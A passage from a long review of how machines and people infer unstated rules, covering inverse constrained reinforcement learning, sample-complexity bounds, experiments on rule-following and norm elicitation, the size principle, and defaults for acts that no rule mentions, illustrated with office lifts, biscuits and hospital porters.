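| Unicycle, second obstacle | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 99.19% | 94.23% |
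| Point mass, rectangular obstacle | 97.62% | 96.92% |

For the quadcopter, active choice cut the share of misclassified points from 5.8% to 0.8%. The gain for the rectangular obstacle was much smaller. Most of the mistakes that active choice avoided were near the boundaries, where a robot most needs an accurate map. The researchers also tested a real robot arm with seven joints but reported no accuracy figures for it because sampling a seven-dimensional space is difficult.

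The method requires the learner to know that the demonstrator wants a short path, so that it can predict which journeys will touch the boundary. A hospital could do the same by sending a porter on an errand where the fastest route would be through the atrium. A newcomer who can only watch has to wait for such an errand to come up.

### What theory guarantees

Theoretical bounds support the same conclusion about temptation. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that explores an environment and sees what the expert would do in each state it reaches. Because many constraints fit, it tries to recover the whole set of costs that explain the expert's behaviour. With S states and A actions, their first algorithm needs at most about

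σ²SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²)

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ε is the error the engineer will tolerate, γ is the discount factor, and σ is a number that grows as the differences in reward between actions shrink. If the smallest non-zero difference becomes ten times smaller, σ becomes about ten times larger and the bound about a hundred times larger. A rule that costs people almost nothing to obey is hard to detect.

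This bound is too loose for planning how much data to collect. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about a million times larger, with everything fixed except γ and its effect on σ. Yue and colleagues' second algorithm saves samples by exploring only behaviour that could still be optimal. In four simulated grids, it learned faster than the first algorithm and four standard exploration methods. In two of the grids, it never recovered the full constraint because some forbidden squares had no effect on what the expert did.

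Yue and colleagues leave open the minimum number of samples that any method would need. Some results on this minimum exist for learning rewards. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) proves that, for some sets of N candidate rewards, the required number of samples grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of N. Doubling N then adds a fixed amount to this minimum.

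*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an upper limit on the expected number of questions needed by a learner that chooses what to ask about rewards. The limit is the initial uncertainty divided by the least information each question provides. If the same reasoning held for rules, a learner facing 16 equally likely rules would start with four bits of uncertainty, and with questions that each provided at least half a bit, it would need at most eight on average to identify the right rule. For constraints, Kim and colleagues bound the number of tasks a learner needs, but say that they ignore finite-sample issues.

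### Which variation to look for

An observer with limited time should look for observations that would be unlikely under the rival explanations. The most useful kinds of variation are, roughly in order:

1. *Violations and other people's reactions.* These help to show whether a rule exists at all, or whether people share a taste or lack the option. Suppose colleagues rebuke 30% of people who break a rule and 0.1% of people who break none. A single rebuke for taking a biscuit then multiplies the odds of a rule by 300, compared with 22 for the 60 colleagues who took nothing.
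2. *Changes in the rule.* Seeing similar people with and without the rule separates what they want from what they may do, provided that the change doesn't alter their tastes. It also shows how tempting the forbidden option is, which the observer needs to know to interpret silence.
3. *Different tasks.* When people have reasons to use different options, the observer can distinguish a forbidden option from one that nobody needed.
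4. *Different stakes.* Larger temptations help to distinguish a ban from a penalty and narrow the range of possible penalties, as in the bus lane.
5. *Different menus.* Adding and removing options can reveal that a norm depends on what else is available, as with the last apple. Menus come last because the observer often still needs an assumption about how the norm works to tell which option it forbids.

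## Errors, violations and other reasons for complying

The biscuit tin calculation assumed that every colleague would obey a ban, and that anyone who wanted a biscuit and was free to have one would take it. Real colleagues forget, misjudge and cheat, and some comply only because everyone else does.

### Goals, rules and mistakes

Even if the front lift is faster and no rule reserves it, a colleague might take the back lift every day because somebody showed it to her in her first week and she never tried the other. The newcomer watching her can't tell this mistake from obedience to a rule.

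Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and all their biases. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), and has to work back to the pair. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so further watching adds nothing. Their argument has four steps:

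1. *Any reward fits.* For every reward, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed policy.
2. *Absurd pairs are among the simplest.* One absurd pair is a person who wants nothing and acts by rote. Another is a perfect planner who wants, at each moment, exactly what she then does. A program for either needs little more than the policy itself. No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces it.
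3. *The opposite reward is about as simple as the true one.* Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner describes someone who wants the reverse of everything and always fails to get it. The behaviour is the same, and the program is barely longer.
4. *The true pair is probably more complicated.* It would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine.

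So preferring simple explanations does not lead the observer to the truth. The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about human biases but do not prove. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent one in which the true pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that in any reasonable language, operations such as adding a minus sign take very little code.

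The argument extends to constraints if the planner takes a permitted set as well as a reward. Each of these accounts fits a colleague who takes the back lift when it runs and the stairs when it doesn't:

| Her ranking, best first | Rule | How she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Back lift, stairs, front lift | None | Picks the best option |
| Front lift, back lift, stairs | Front lift forbidden | Picks the best permitted option |
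| Front lift, back lift, stairs | None | Never thinks of the front lift |
| Front lift, stairs, back lift | None | Picks the option she likes least |

Most constraint-learning methods assume the reward is known. If the newcomer knew that she ranked the front lift first and the stairs last, only a rule or an oversight could explain her behaviour, but the newcomer could not tell which from her choices.

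Constraint learners usually assume the maximum entropy model, which allows for mistakes but treats them as independent. Suppose a hospital porter can reach the west wing in 2 minutes through the lobby or 4 by the back corridor. With β at 1 per minute, a porter free to use either route takes the corridor about 12% of the time. The chance of ten such trips in a row is one in 1.7 billion, so the learner infers a ban on the lobby. But a porter who knows only the corridor route will also take it on all ten trips, even if there is no ban. The model handles carelessness much better than ignorance or bias, which produce the same mistake every time.

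Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can make progress on the problem only by adding "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person is going wrong, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Psychology can supply others. Owain Evans and colleagues, for instance, specified in advance what form a bias such as short-sighted planning would take, then inferred people's preferences and biases together. In the office, it would be enough to assume that most people try the nearer lift within their first month. Forty colleagues would then be unlikely to have all overlooked it, though one might have.

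The newcomer can also ask the colleague for her reasons. Her answer is also behaviour, and a perverse enough planner could produce it from any reward, so it helps only if the newcomer assumes that people usually know their reasons and report them honestly. That assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality, and the newcomer can check it by asking people about rules that are already public.

### What one breach proves

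If everyone obeys bans, seeing one colleague take a biscuit proves that there is no ban, but if people sometimes break rules, it is only evidence against one. Suppose, as before, that one colleague in 20 would take a biscuit if the office allowed it, and that the newcomer initially gives a ban a 20% chance. Suppose also that one in ten of these tempted colleagues would take one despite a ban.

| What the newcomer sees | Chance of a ban if nobody breaks bans | Chance of a ban if one tempted colleague in ten does |
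|---|---|---|
| 60 people leave the tin alone | 84% | 80% |
| 60 leave it alone, 1 takes a biscuit | 0% | 29% |
| 60 leave it alone, 2 take biscuits | 0% | 4% |

Each biscuit divides the odds of a ban by ten, because a taker is ten times as likely without a ban as with one.

The newcomer needs to know the rate of disobedience to do this calculation, and can't learn it by watching the tin. If one passer-by in 200 takes a biscuit, perhaps 5% of people are tempted and a tenth of those ignore a ban, or perhaps only 0.5% are tempted and there is no ban. (The share of households that mow on Sundays depended on the same two unknowns.) Watching a tin in the staff kitchen, where no rule applies, would again distinguish these explanations, because it would show how many people are tempted.

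Methods that learn hard constraints, such as Scobee and Sastry's, assume that nobody breaks bans, so one lapse in the recordings is enough to exclude the true rule. The maximum entropy model, which Liu and colleagues recommend for representing people's limited rationality, does not help here because it allows for the expert's mistakes only among permitted routes and gives a forbidden route a probability of zero.

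A soft constraint can accommodate lapses because it limits only the average rate of violations, but the learner then treats the lapses as permitted. If porters lapse and cut through the atrium on one trip in 20, the learner may infer that 5% is acceptable. A robot that maximizes reward will then cut through on 5% of its trips, choosing those where the shortcut saves the most time.

A lapse affects confidence estimates more as it would affect the newcomer's judgement. In the confidence-aware method described earlier, nine demonstrations in a path's favour gave a lower bound of 79% on the share of people who would judge it safe. By the same calculation, adding one demonstration against the path would lower the bound to 69%. With 99 in favour, one against would lower it only from 98% to 96%.

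Experiments with imperfect experts are mildly encouraging, since Kim and colleagues' learner still found a safe policy when the expert's movements were noisy. But an expert who breaks a rule whenever it is worth breaking presents a harder problem than random noise, because the breaches occur exactly where a learner would otherwise find evidence of the rule.

### Four reasons to take the back lift

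Colleagues who all avoid the front lift may do so because they think visitors should have it, because they fear a reprimand, out of habit, or because they copy each other. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a *social norm* as a rule that enough people prefer to follow provided that they expect enough others to follow it (an *empirical expectation*) and believe that enough others think they ought to follow it (a *normative expectation*). A normative expectation may or may not include the threat of punishment.

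A *custom*, by contrast, is something people would do whatever others did or thought, because it suits them, like opening an umbrella in the rain. If everyone takes the back lift because it stops beside the coffee machine, the office has a custom. If everyone would rather use the front lift but expects the others to abstain and to disapprove, it has a norm. The two offices produce identical records. (Bicchieri's definition also leaves out moral rules that a person would follow alone, which count as norms in the broader sense used so far.)

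The reasons come apart when circumstances change. In each column below, one thing changes and the rest stays as it was:

| Why a colleague avoids the front lift | Breaches go unpunished | Most colleagues start using it | Colleagues stop minding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the rule is right | Still avoids it | Still avoids it | Still avoids it |
| Fears a reprimand from the manager | Uses it | Still avoids it | Still avoids it |
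| Habit | Still avoids it | Still avoids it | Still avoids it |
| Copies others | Still avoids it | Uses it | Still avoids it |
| Follows a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, with no fear of punishment | Still avoids it | Uses it | Uses it |

Conviction and habit look the same in all three columns, but they would differ if the back lift broke down. Someone acting out of habit would probably try the front lift, while someone acting out of conviction would take the stairs.

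### Paying people to break a rule

Experimenters can create such changes on purpose. In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) gave each participant €8 and a stick figure to walk across a screen past five red traffic lights. Every second cost €0.08. Each light turned green after five seconds, but participants could walk on at any time. Waiting at all five lights cost them €2 of the €6 they could otherwise have kept. The instructions stated that the rule was to wait for green. Nobody else gained or lost by what they did.

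In the main experiment, which had 600 participants, 62.5% of those who read the rule waited at every light. In a much smaller group told only that the lights would change, 12.5% did. Stating the rule therefore mattered far more than people's familiarity with traffic lights.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov then used waiting times to predict behaviour in a different task. Groups of four played ten rounds of a game in which each player could keep tokens or put them into a pool that benefited everybody. Without telling the players, the experimenters grouped longer waiters together and shorter waiters together. Both kinds of group initially contributed about 58% of their tokens. By the last round, the longer waiters were contributing 64% and the shorter waiters 29%.

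In randomly mixed groups, the people who had waited longer did not contribute more, which counts against generosity as an explanation. They responded somewhat more to what the others gave, but the evidence for this was statistically weak. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov conclude that rule-followers obey a norm of contributing as long as others do. The sorting was rough, since many members of the "rule-breaking" groups had waited at every light.

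A critic could say that participants waited only to please the experimenter. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept this description but argue that wanting to do what the experimenter expects is itself a sensitivity to norms. Their instructions also stated the rule outright, which is a more serious limit on what the experiment can show about inferring unstated rules.

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) simplified the task to a single light and ran versions of it online with 14,034 people. Following the rule cost participants about half of what they could have earned. In the basic version, 70% followed it, or 58% if they first had to answer questions showing that they understood the cost. When an abstract screen replaced the traffic light, 60% followed the rule. Gächter and colleagues also cite a study in which the same people did another abstract task twice, a month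 apart. Compliance was 61% the first time and 62% the second, and individuals' tendencies were stable.

To separate the motives, they asked about 160 people what they would do if various shares of others disapproved of breaking the rule, and a similar number what they would do if various shares of others followed it. This is close to a direct test for Bicchieri's conditional preferences:

| Type of response | When others' disapproval varied | When others' conduct varied |
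|---|---|---|
| Always follows the rule | 19% | 20% |
| Never follows it | 29% | 34% |
| Follows it once enough others disapprove or comply | 30% | 31% |
| No steady pattern | 22% | 15% |

Well over half of people followed the rule in the basic task, but only about a fifth followed it regardless of others. Many of those who followed it in the basic task must have done so because of what they expected others to do or think, even though they were anonymous and alone.

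Adding other motives to comply made less difference than an economist might expect. In a further experiment, 55% of participants followed the rule in the basic version, and 61% did when breaking it also cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. Adding a 10% chance that rule-breakers would lose all their earnings made almost no further difference, while a 90% chance raised compliance to 78%.

Participants mainly imitated violations, not compliance. After doing the task once, they repeated it while watching recordings of others. The compliance rate was 77% among people who watched nobody. Seeing everyone obey barely changed that rate, but seeing six people break the rule reduced it to 55%. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) also found that violations trigger further violations. So if the second colleague saw the first take her biscuit,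 the newcomer should not divide the odds of a ban by ten for each biscuit.

### Paying people to describe a norm

These experiments measure how willing people are to follow a rule they know. To identify the rule without inferring it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, Krupka and Weber asked people who were not making the choice (*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, 2013). Their 199 raters read about a person dividing money with a stranger. In one version, the person starts with $10 and may give some away. In the other, both start with $5, and the person may give or take up to $5. The possible final divisions are the same in both versions.

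Raters judged each act on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earned a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen act matched the most common rating in their session. The bonus gave them a reason to report what they thought others would say instead of their private opinion.

People rated ending with $8 and leaving the stranger $2 at −0.44 for social appropriateness when it meant giving $2, and at −0.67 when it meant taking $3, on a scale from −1 to 1. Krupka and Weber predicted that more people would split the money equally in the taking version, where every selfish alternative was rated worse. They then had 106 other people make the choice with real money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17% split the money equally in the giving version and 37% in the taking version.

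They also estimated how much people care about the norm, by assuming that the value of an act is

β × (money kept) + γ × (appropriateness rating).

With β at 0.656 and γ at 1.858, moving from the bottom of the scale to the top is worth 2 × 1.858 / 0.656, or about $5.66. This figure assumes that people trade the norm off against money. It is an average over everyone, so it does not show whether some people would refuse to take money however high the stakes.

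In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) repeated the rating task with a representative sample of American adults and confirmed that people judge taking more harshly than giving. However, about half of the participants who used Krupka and Weber's paid method misunderstood the task at first. Another group simply rated the acts, without a bonus. Their ratings showed the largest gap between giving and taking, and best predicted what Krupka and Weber's participants had done with the money. Huffman and colleagues cite a different comparison, without the taking version, in which the paid method predicted best, so it is unclear which method observers should prefer.

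### What asking can repair

The dinner guest took an apple from a full basket but left the last apple. Her two choices fitted six norms and did not reveal whether she wanted an apple. An observer can sometimes find out by asking people at similar dinners what is acceptable. Suppose they condemn taking the last apple but see nothing wrong with leaving a full basket untouched. If the guest shares and obeys that norm, she was free to refuse the apple from the full basket, so she took it because she wanted it. If people also condemn leaving a full basket untouched, she may have taken the apple only to comply, and the observer still doesn't know whether she wanted it.

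People's answers about norms can also be biased by self-interest. Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026), in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, asked 2,512 people to judge a way of dividing the pay for a task they had just done. Those who stood to gain from it rated it as more appropriate than those who stood to lose. The gap disappeared when the researchers paid people for matching the most common rating. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, with more than 1,200 participants, is one of the studies that found such payments made little difference when raters had nothing at stake.

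Paying raters to match each other could introduce a different error, because they can agree on anything that stands out. Fallucchi and colleagues tested this with a story about a doctor who ignores a beggar. As a decoy, they mentioned an article that called such behaviour very socially appropriate. Paid raters were no more inclined to follow the decoy than unpaid ones. An earlier test by Fallucchi and Nosenzo, *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, also found the method robust, except, according to Huffman and colleagues, in situations without a clear norm. This exception is a problem for an observer trying to discover whether a norm exists, who would be warned by wide disagreement among raters but could mistake agreement on a decoy for a norm.

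People may also give the answer that sounds respectable. In *Measuring Norms*, Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2022) looked for this bias in a two-step method that first asks people for their own views and then asks others to guess them. They found only a small effect that was not statistically significant. Huffman and colleagues still advise caution about unpaid answers where a norm is controversial.

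Even an accurate rating describes what a group approves of, not why one member complies. To connect the two, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had another 205 people rate the acts in their games using Krupka and Weber's method, and combined the ratings with the original players' waiting times at the lights. Players who had waited longer tended to give the norm more weight in their choices.

Asking people about norms also requires knowing which questions to ask. Krupka and Weber could list all eleven acts open to their participants, but a newcomer who has never wondered about the front lift will not ask whether using it is appropriate. Watching forty colleagues walk past it gives the newcomer a reason to ask.

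## Learning implicit human norms

Young children learn many rules before they can ask about them, and with little formal teaching. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite research that found parents rarely taught moral rules explicitly in conversations with their children, and usually said only "no!" or "don't!" when they did. Yet three-year-olds already have a subtle understanding of rules, and sometimes learn one from a single example. If engineers knew how children do this, they might be able to build machines that need fewer demonstrations.

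### The size principle

Ordinary statistical reasoning may partly explain how people learn implicit norms. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this reasoning with a game. A friend has dice with between 6 and 10 sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times without telling you which it is. Every roll comes up lower than 6. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but a 10-sided die would probably have given some higher numbers.

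A die with k sides produces any particular sequence of 12 rolls with probability (1/k)^12. The six-sided die is therefore (10/6)^12, or about 460, times as likely as the ten-sided one to produce these rolls. If the friend has one die of each kind, the chance that she is rolling the six-sided one is about 83%. When several hypotheses fit the examples, each new example adds the most support to the hypothesis that allows the fewest possible examples, which psychologists call the *size principle*.

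*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) applies the principle to moral rules. Many of these rules forbid doing something but not letting it happen. A child who learns not to break promises doesn't usually conclude that she must also stop her brother from breaking his. Some researchers think that people are born with this distinction. The size principle offers another explanation, because a child's own broken promises are only some of the promises that get broken. Under the wider rule, adults would sometimes scold her for failing to stop her brother. Suppose half of her scoldings would be for that. Five scoldings, all for things she did herself, would then multiply the odds of the narrower rule over the wider one by 2^5, or 32.

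Under the size principle, one scolding would only double the odds, so the principle can't be the whole explanation. Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that participants in the 2016 research inferred that the rule was about acts from just one example of someone deliberately causing an outcome. Ayars and Nichols suggest people have noticed that most rules they know are about acts, and expect the next one to be too. They call this expectation an *overhypothesis*, meaning a belief about what kinds of rule are common.

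For example, someone who has learned 20 rules, 18 of them about acts, might reasonably give the next rule an 86% chance of being about acts. This estimate adds one imaginary rule of each kind to the count, a standard way to avoid overconfidence. An example that doubles the odds then raises the chance to 93%. A machine that had already learned many human norms could also start with a good guess about what the next one will look like, but a machine that learns each constraint from scratch has no such expectation.

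### Ribbons on an island

Partington and colleagues tested whether people use the size principle to decide whom a rule applies to. They told 480 adults about an island with about 100 inhabitants, split between two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video that described four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, as each breaking a rule, and decided whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

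The researchers varied the size of the group that the examples came from. If that group makes up 20% of the island and the rule bans ribbons for everyone, four violations picked at random would all come from it only once in 625 times (0.2 to the power of 4). If it makes up 80%, this would happen about 41% of the time. The table compares the participants' answers with those of an ideal learner who initially thinks the narrow and wide rules equally likely and treats the four examples as independent random draws:

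| Size of the group with the violations | Factor in favour of the narrow rule | Ideal learner's chance that the rule covers everyone | Adults who applied it to the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | 625 | 0.2% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 | 29% | 48% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 71% |

The adults' answers shifted in the direction the size principle predicts, but they applied the rule to outsiders far more often than the ideal learner would. Partington and colleagues found the same gap with their own statistical model, and suggest that people may favour inclusive rules. Some participants may also have doubted that the examples in the video were chosen at random.

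That doubt would be reasonable, since the size principle depends on how someone chose the examples. Suppose a guide walks along the beach, stops at each ribbon-wearer and says whether that person is breaking a rule. If the first four happen to be Glerks, and all are breaking it, the fact that they are all Glerks is no evidence about whether the rule also covers Hibbles, because the guide would have said the same about those four either way.

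In a second experiment with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds adjusted their answers to the size of the group, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless of the evidence.

These results count against the rival theory that people automatically treat whatever a group does as a rule for that group. The groups and their clothes were equally distinct whether the examples came from a small group or a large one, so an automatic bias would not explain why the answers changed. But other experiments suggest that children do turn habits into rules. Partington and colleagues describe work by Roberts and others in which children heard that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones. Most children between three and twelve said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat a red berry, although nobody had mentioned a rule.

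### Examples of obedience

In the video, someone pointed out that the islanders were breaking a rule, whereas a robot learning from demonstrations usually sees only people who comply. When the examples are violations, the size principle favours the rule that forbids least. When they are compliant behaviour, it favours the smallest permitted set, and so the rule that forbids most.

Suppose a hospital porter has four possible routes and takes the back corridor on all ten trips. If the porter picked at random among the permitted routes, this record would be 4^10, or about a million, times as likely with only the corridor permitted as with all four routes permitted. A learner that reasoned this way would infer that everything the porter didn't do was forbidden, which is the trivial constraint that Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule is meant to avoid.

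Porters mostly take the quickest permitted route rather than picking one at random, so an unused slow route reveals little about whether that route is forbidden. The same is true of the untouched magazines on the reception desk. People in an office lift almost never sing or smoke, so a record of lift journeys would show both as similarly rare, even though only smoking is against the rules.

Children also compare people's choices with random choice to work out what they like. Partington and colleagues cite an experiment in which someone took blue flowers from a box that held mostly red circles. Three- and four-year-olds inferred that the person preferred blue flowers, since a random picker would have taken mostly circles. The inference seems sensible, although a person obeying a rule to take only flowers would have picked the same things.

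It also matters how many different people an observer has watched. Endress and Ahmed (2022) point out a similar problem in language learning. To learn that English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", people need to meet the ending on many different verbs, and hearing "walked" repeatedly doesn't help. Likewise, in the biscuit tin example, sixty colleagues were better evidence than one colleague watched sixty times.

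Some methods give machines examples closer to the ones in the video. Liu and colleagues mention a growing body of research on learning from human interventions. If a safety driver grabs the wheel whenever a self-driving car does something unacceptable, each grab marks a particular act as wrong, as a scolding does. Interventions can also cover tasks that people can't demonstrate because they can't operate the machine directly. But the machine has to misbehave, or come close to it, before anyone corrects it.

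### What no rule mentions

A learner will meet acts that none of its examples cover, however many examples it has seen. It then needs a default, which philosophers call a *closure principle*. The *natural liberty principle* allows anything that no rule forbids, while the *residual prohibition principle* forbids anything that no rule allows.

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that people use both defaults, depending on which rules they have been given. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the experiment and extended it. They told 120 adults about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice that contained only two rules. One group read that mice were allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, another that they must not visit them, and a third that they must. Everyone then rated a visit to the green barn,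 which the book didn't mention, on scales from 1 to 6:

| Rules for the red and yellow barns | Green barn is permissible | Green barn is forbidden | Green barn is obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

The first two rows make sense if readers assume that whoever wrote the book knew the rules and wanted to be helpful. If mice could go anywhere, the writer would have no reason to list two barns they may visit, so a list of permissions probably means that everything else is off limits. Similarly, the writer would have no reason to list two forbidden barns if all of them were forbidden.

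The results for obligations are less clear. On average, adults were slightly inclined to think that mice who must visit two barns may also visit a third, but their permissibility ratings were spread almost as widely as a six-point scale allows. Many adults must therefore have answered near one end or the other, which suggests disagreement between them more than individual uncertainty. Stegall and colleagues also tested 103 children aged four to six, in a study that was still recruiting, and report that children and adults drew opposite conclusions from obligations.

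A demonstration shows a robot that an act is allowed, but not necessarily that everything else is forbidden. For example, a porter who is just delivering parcels isn't trying to be informative, and has no reason to take a permitted route that happens to be slow. The robot would be right to treat all other routes as forbidden if the porter were a teacher who had set out to show it every permitted one.

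AI agents that work from written requests are closer to the mice. If a user writes "tidy the shared folder, but leave the contracts alone", the natural liberty principle implies that the agent may do as it likes with everything else. If the user writes "you may rename files and move them", the residual prohibition principle implies that it may not delete any. Many requests contain both kinds of instruction. Nichols and Gaus found that people who read one permission and one prohibition still tended to assume liberty, but less so when the unmentioned act might be harmful.

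This exception suggests a sensible default for machines. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the user would object to any given unmentioned act, and that asking takes half a minute of the user's time. If the agent moves a file and the user objects, putting it back takes two minutes, so the expected loss from moving it without asking is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 minutes. If it deletes a file that takes two hours to recreate, the expected loss is 0.1 × 120 = 12 minutes. The agent should move the file without asking, but ask before deleting it, even though the instructions mention neither act.

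### Keeping a distance on the motorway

Traffic is a popular subject for constraint learning because drivers follow many conventions that no highway code spells out. Liu and colleagues give the example of the gap drivers leave when merging on a motorway. Drivers accept small gaps when traffic is slow and dense and the weather is good, and leave larger ones when traffic is fast and sparse or the weather is bad.

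A learner can infer the wrong norm if the rules it can represent are too simple. Suppose recordings show drivers leaving a gap of 8 metres at 4 metres per second in a jam, and 60 metres at 30 metres per second on an open road. If the learner can only represent a fixed minimum distance, that minimum can't be more than 8 metres, because a hard constraint has to permit every demonstration. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers that distance in about a quarter of a second. If the learner can also divide distance by speed, it can find a far better rule, "stay two seconds behind", which fits both recordings exactly.

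A learner that can express more rules also needs more varied recordings. Five ranges of speed, three levels of traffic and two kinds of weather make 30 situations, and the safe gap might be different in each. Recordings made only on dry days would include no examples from half of them. The learner could fill in the missing situations by assuming that gaps change smoothly with speed, but the recordings wouldn't show how much more room to leave in the rain.

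Recordings of real traffic, such as those Gaurav and colleagues used, also don't include the true rules, so researchers can't check a learned rule against them. They can measure whether a car that obeys the learned rule drives like the people in the recordings, but several rules may pass that test, and those rules may make the car drive differently on a road that the recordings don't include.

### The language a rule is written in

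The choice of rule language also affects whether people can read the result. Most recent methods store the constraint in a neural network that scores each step. Liu and colleagues describe a more flexible version that scores a whole path at once, so it can represent rules that don't break down into separate steps, such as "use the front lift no more than once a day". With either method, the hospital would get a long list of numbers that nobody could check against the rules they had in mind.

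Logical formulas are easier to inspect. Cho and colleagues note that earlier methods for learning them were mostly limited to simple statements that hold all the time, such as "x is always less than 3", or to templates that an engineer supplied. Their method can build formulas freely, but each one still consists of comparisons between a single measurement and a number. For a robot with κ measurements, the method starts from 6κ + 8κ² basic formulas, which is 152 for four measurements and 3,320 for twenty.

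Such a learner can discover "don't enter the blue area until you have been near a green one" if it measures distances to both areas, but it can discover "don't start eating until the host does" only if somebody has included a measurement of whether the host is eating. Human norms often refer to things like ownership, seniority or whose turn it is, so choosing the measurements may require much of the knowledge that the learner was supposed to acquire.

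### Learning from and with other agents

Only four of the 18 entries in Liu and colleagues' table of methods handle more than one agent. Norms are mostly about how people treat each other, so learning them one person at a time misses much of the evidence.

Researchers have used games to study norms because the rewards in a game are known. If a Pac-Man player repeatedly passes up the chance to eat a ghost for points, researchers can tell how much reward the player is giving up. In 2019, Noothigattu and colleagues used Pac-Man to combine learned constraints with the pursuit of reward. Later work, including a 2024 study by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, turned to games with several agents and to *Bayesian rule induction*, in which the learner assigns a probability to each rule on a list of possible rules and updates the probabilities as it watches other agents.

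When agents all learn from one another, they can end up following a norm that nobody set. Suppose the biscuits on the reception desk are for everybody, but the first 60 people to pass happen not to be hungry. A newcomer who initially thought a ban 20% likely now thinks it 84% likely and leaves the biscuits alone, as does the next newcomer. After a few years, the whole staff may avoid the biscuits because they saw others do so.

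Someone who joins at that point and applies the same formula will count 60 more abstentions as evidence, although none of them reflects how tempting the biscuits are. The newcomer would wrongly conclude that someone had banned the biscuits. But if everyone now expects the others to abstain and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't, the office has a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. Robots that join an office in large numbers could create norms in this way, or preserve ones that people were about to abandon.

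### Rules with no evident purpose

Some norms seem to benefit nobody. For example, everyone in an office might walk clockwise round the atrium, though nobody remembers why. A learner may well miss this rule, because obeying it takes almost no extra effort. An engineer who did notice it might delete it to save the robot a few seconds.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield argued in 2019 that such "silly rules" may help a group, for example by giving people frequent, easily obtained evidence about whether the group enforces its rules. Suppose colleagues rebuke 80% of breaches in an office that takes rules seriously, and 10% in one that doesn't. In her first month, a newcomer sees four people walk anticlockwise, and colleagues rebuke three of them. Each rebuke multiplies the odds that the office takes rules seriously by 8, and the one unrebuked breach divides them by 4.5, so the four observations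 multiply the odds by about 114.

The newcomer may care much more about whether colleagues would defend her if somebody read her personnel file. But people rarely read each other's files, so she could wait years for direct evidence. If offices that enforce small rules also tend to enforce important ones, she can infer an answer within weeks by watching whether people enforce the small rules in the atrium.

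A robot that takes the shorter route could make this evidence misleading. If people don't bother to rebuke machines, each of its trips looks like a breach that the office tolerated, and a newcomer who counted two of them would divide her odds that the rule exists by about 20. She might learn to ignore what robots do, but then she would also learn nothing from robots that obey the rule.

Some pointless rules waste time, and others mainly serve to embarrass outsiders who haven't learned them, so a machine need not preserve them all. But a learner can't tell from people's behaviour whether a rule is pointless or merely unexplained. People might walk clockwise because a door on one side once hit someone as it opened, and that door may still be there.

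### Rules in writing and rules in conduct

People also state rules in writing, from employee handbooks to advice columns, and language models learn from huge quantities of such text. This gives them evidence that a record of behaviour lacks. From a sentence such as "the front lift is for visitors", a reader can tell which act is forbidden, and that staff avoid the lift because of a rule rather than because it is slow. The reader can also infer what the writer left out, as the participants did with the barns.

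But text has gaps too. Partington and colleagues point out that outside the law, people rarely state the full scope of a rule. The sign by the lift doesn't mention colleagues on crutches or deliveries for visitors. People also have little reason to write down rules that everyone they know already follows. And what they write may be stricter than what they do. If a sign gives a speed limit of 30 and most drivers do 34, whether to rely on the sign or the traffic depends on whether the aim is to know the law or to predict how people drive.

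Text and conduct are most useful together, because text can suggest which rules might exist and conduct can help test whether people follow them here. If the newcomer had read a handbook from a similar office that reserved its biscuits for visitors, she might have put the initial chance of a ban at 80% instead of 20%, and the same 60 abstentions would have raised her estimate to 99% instead of 84%.

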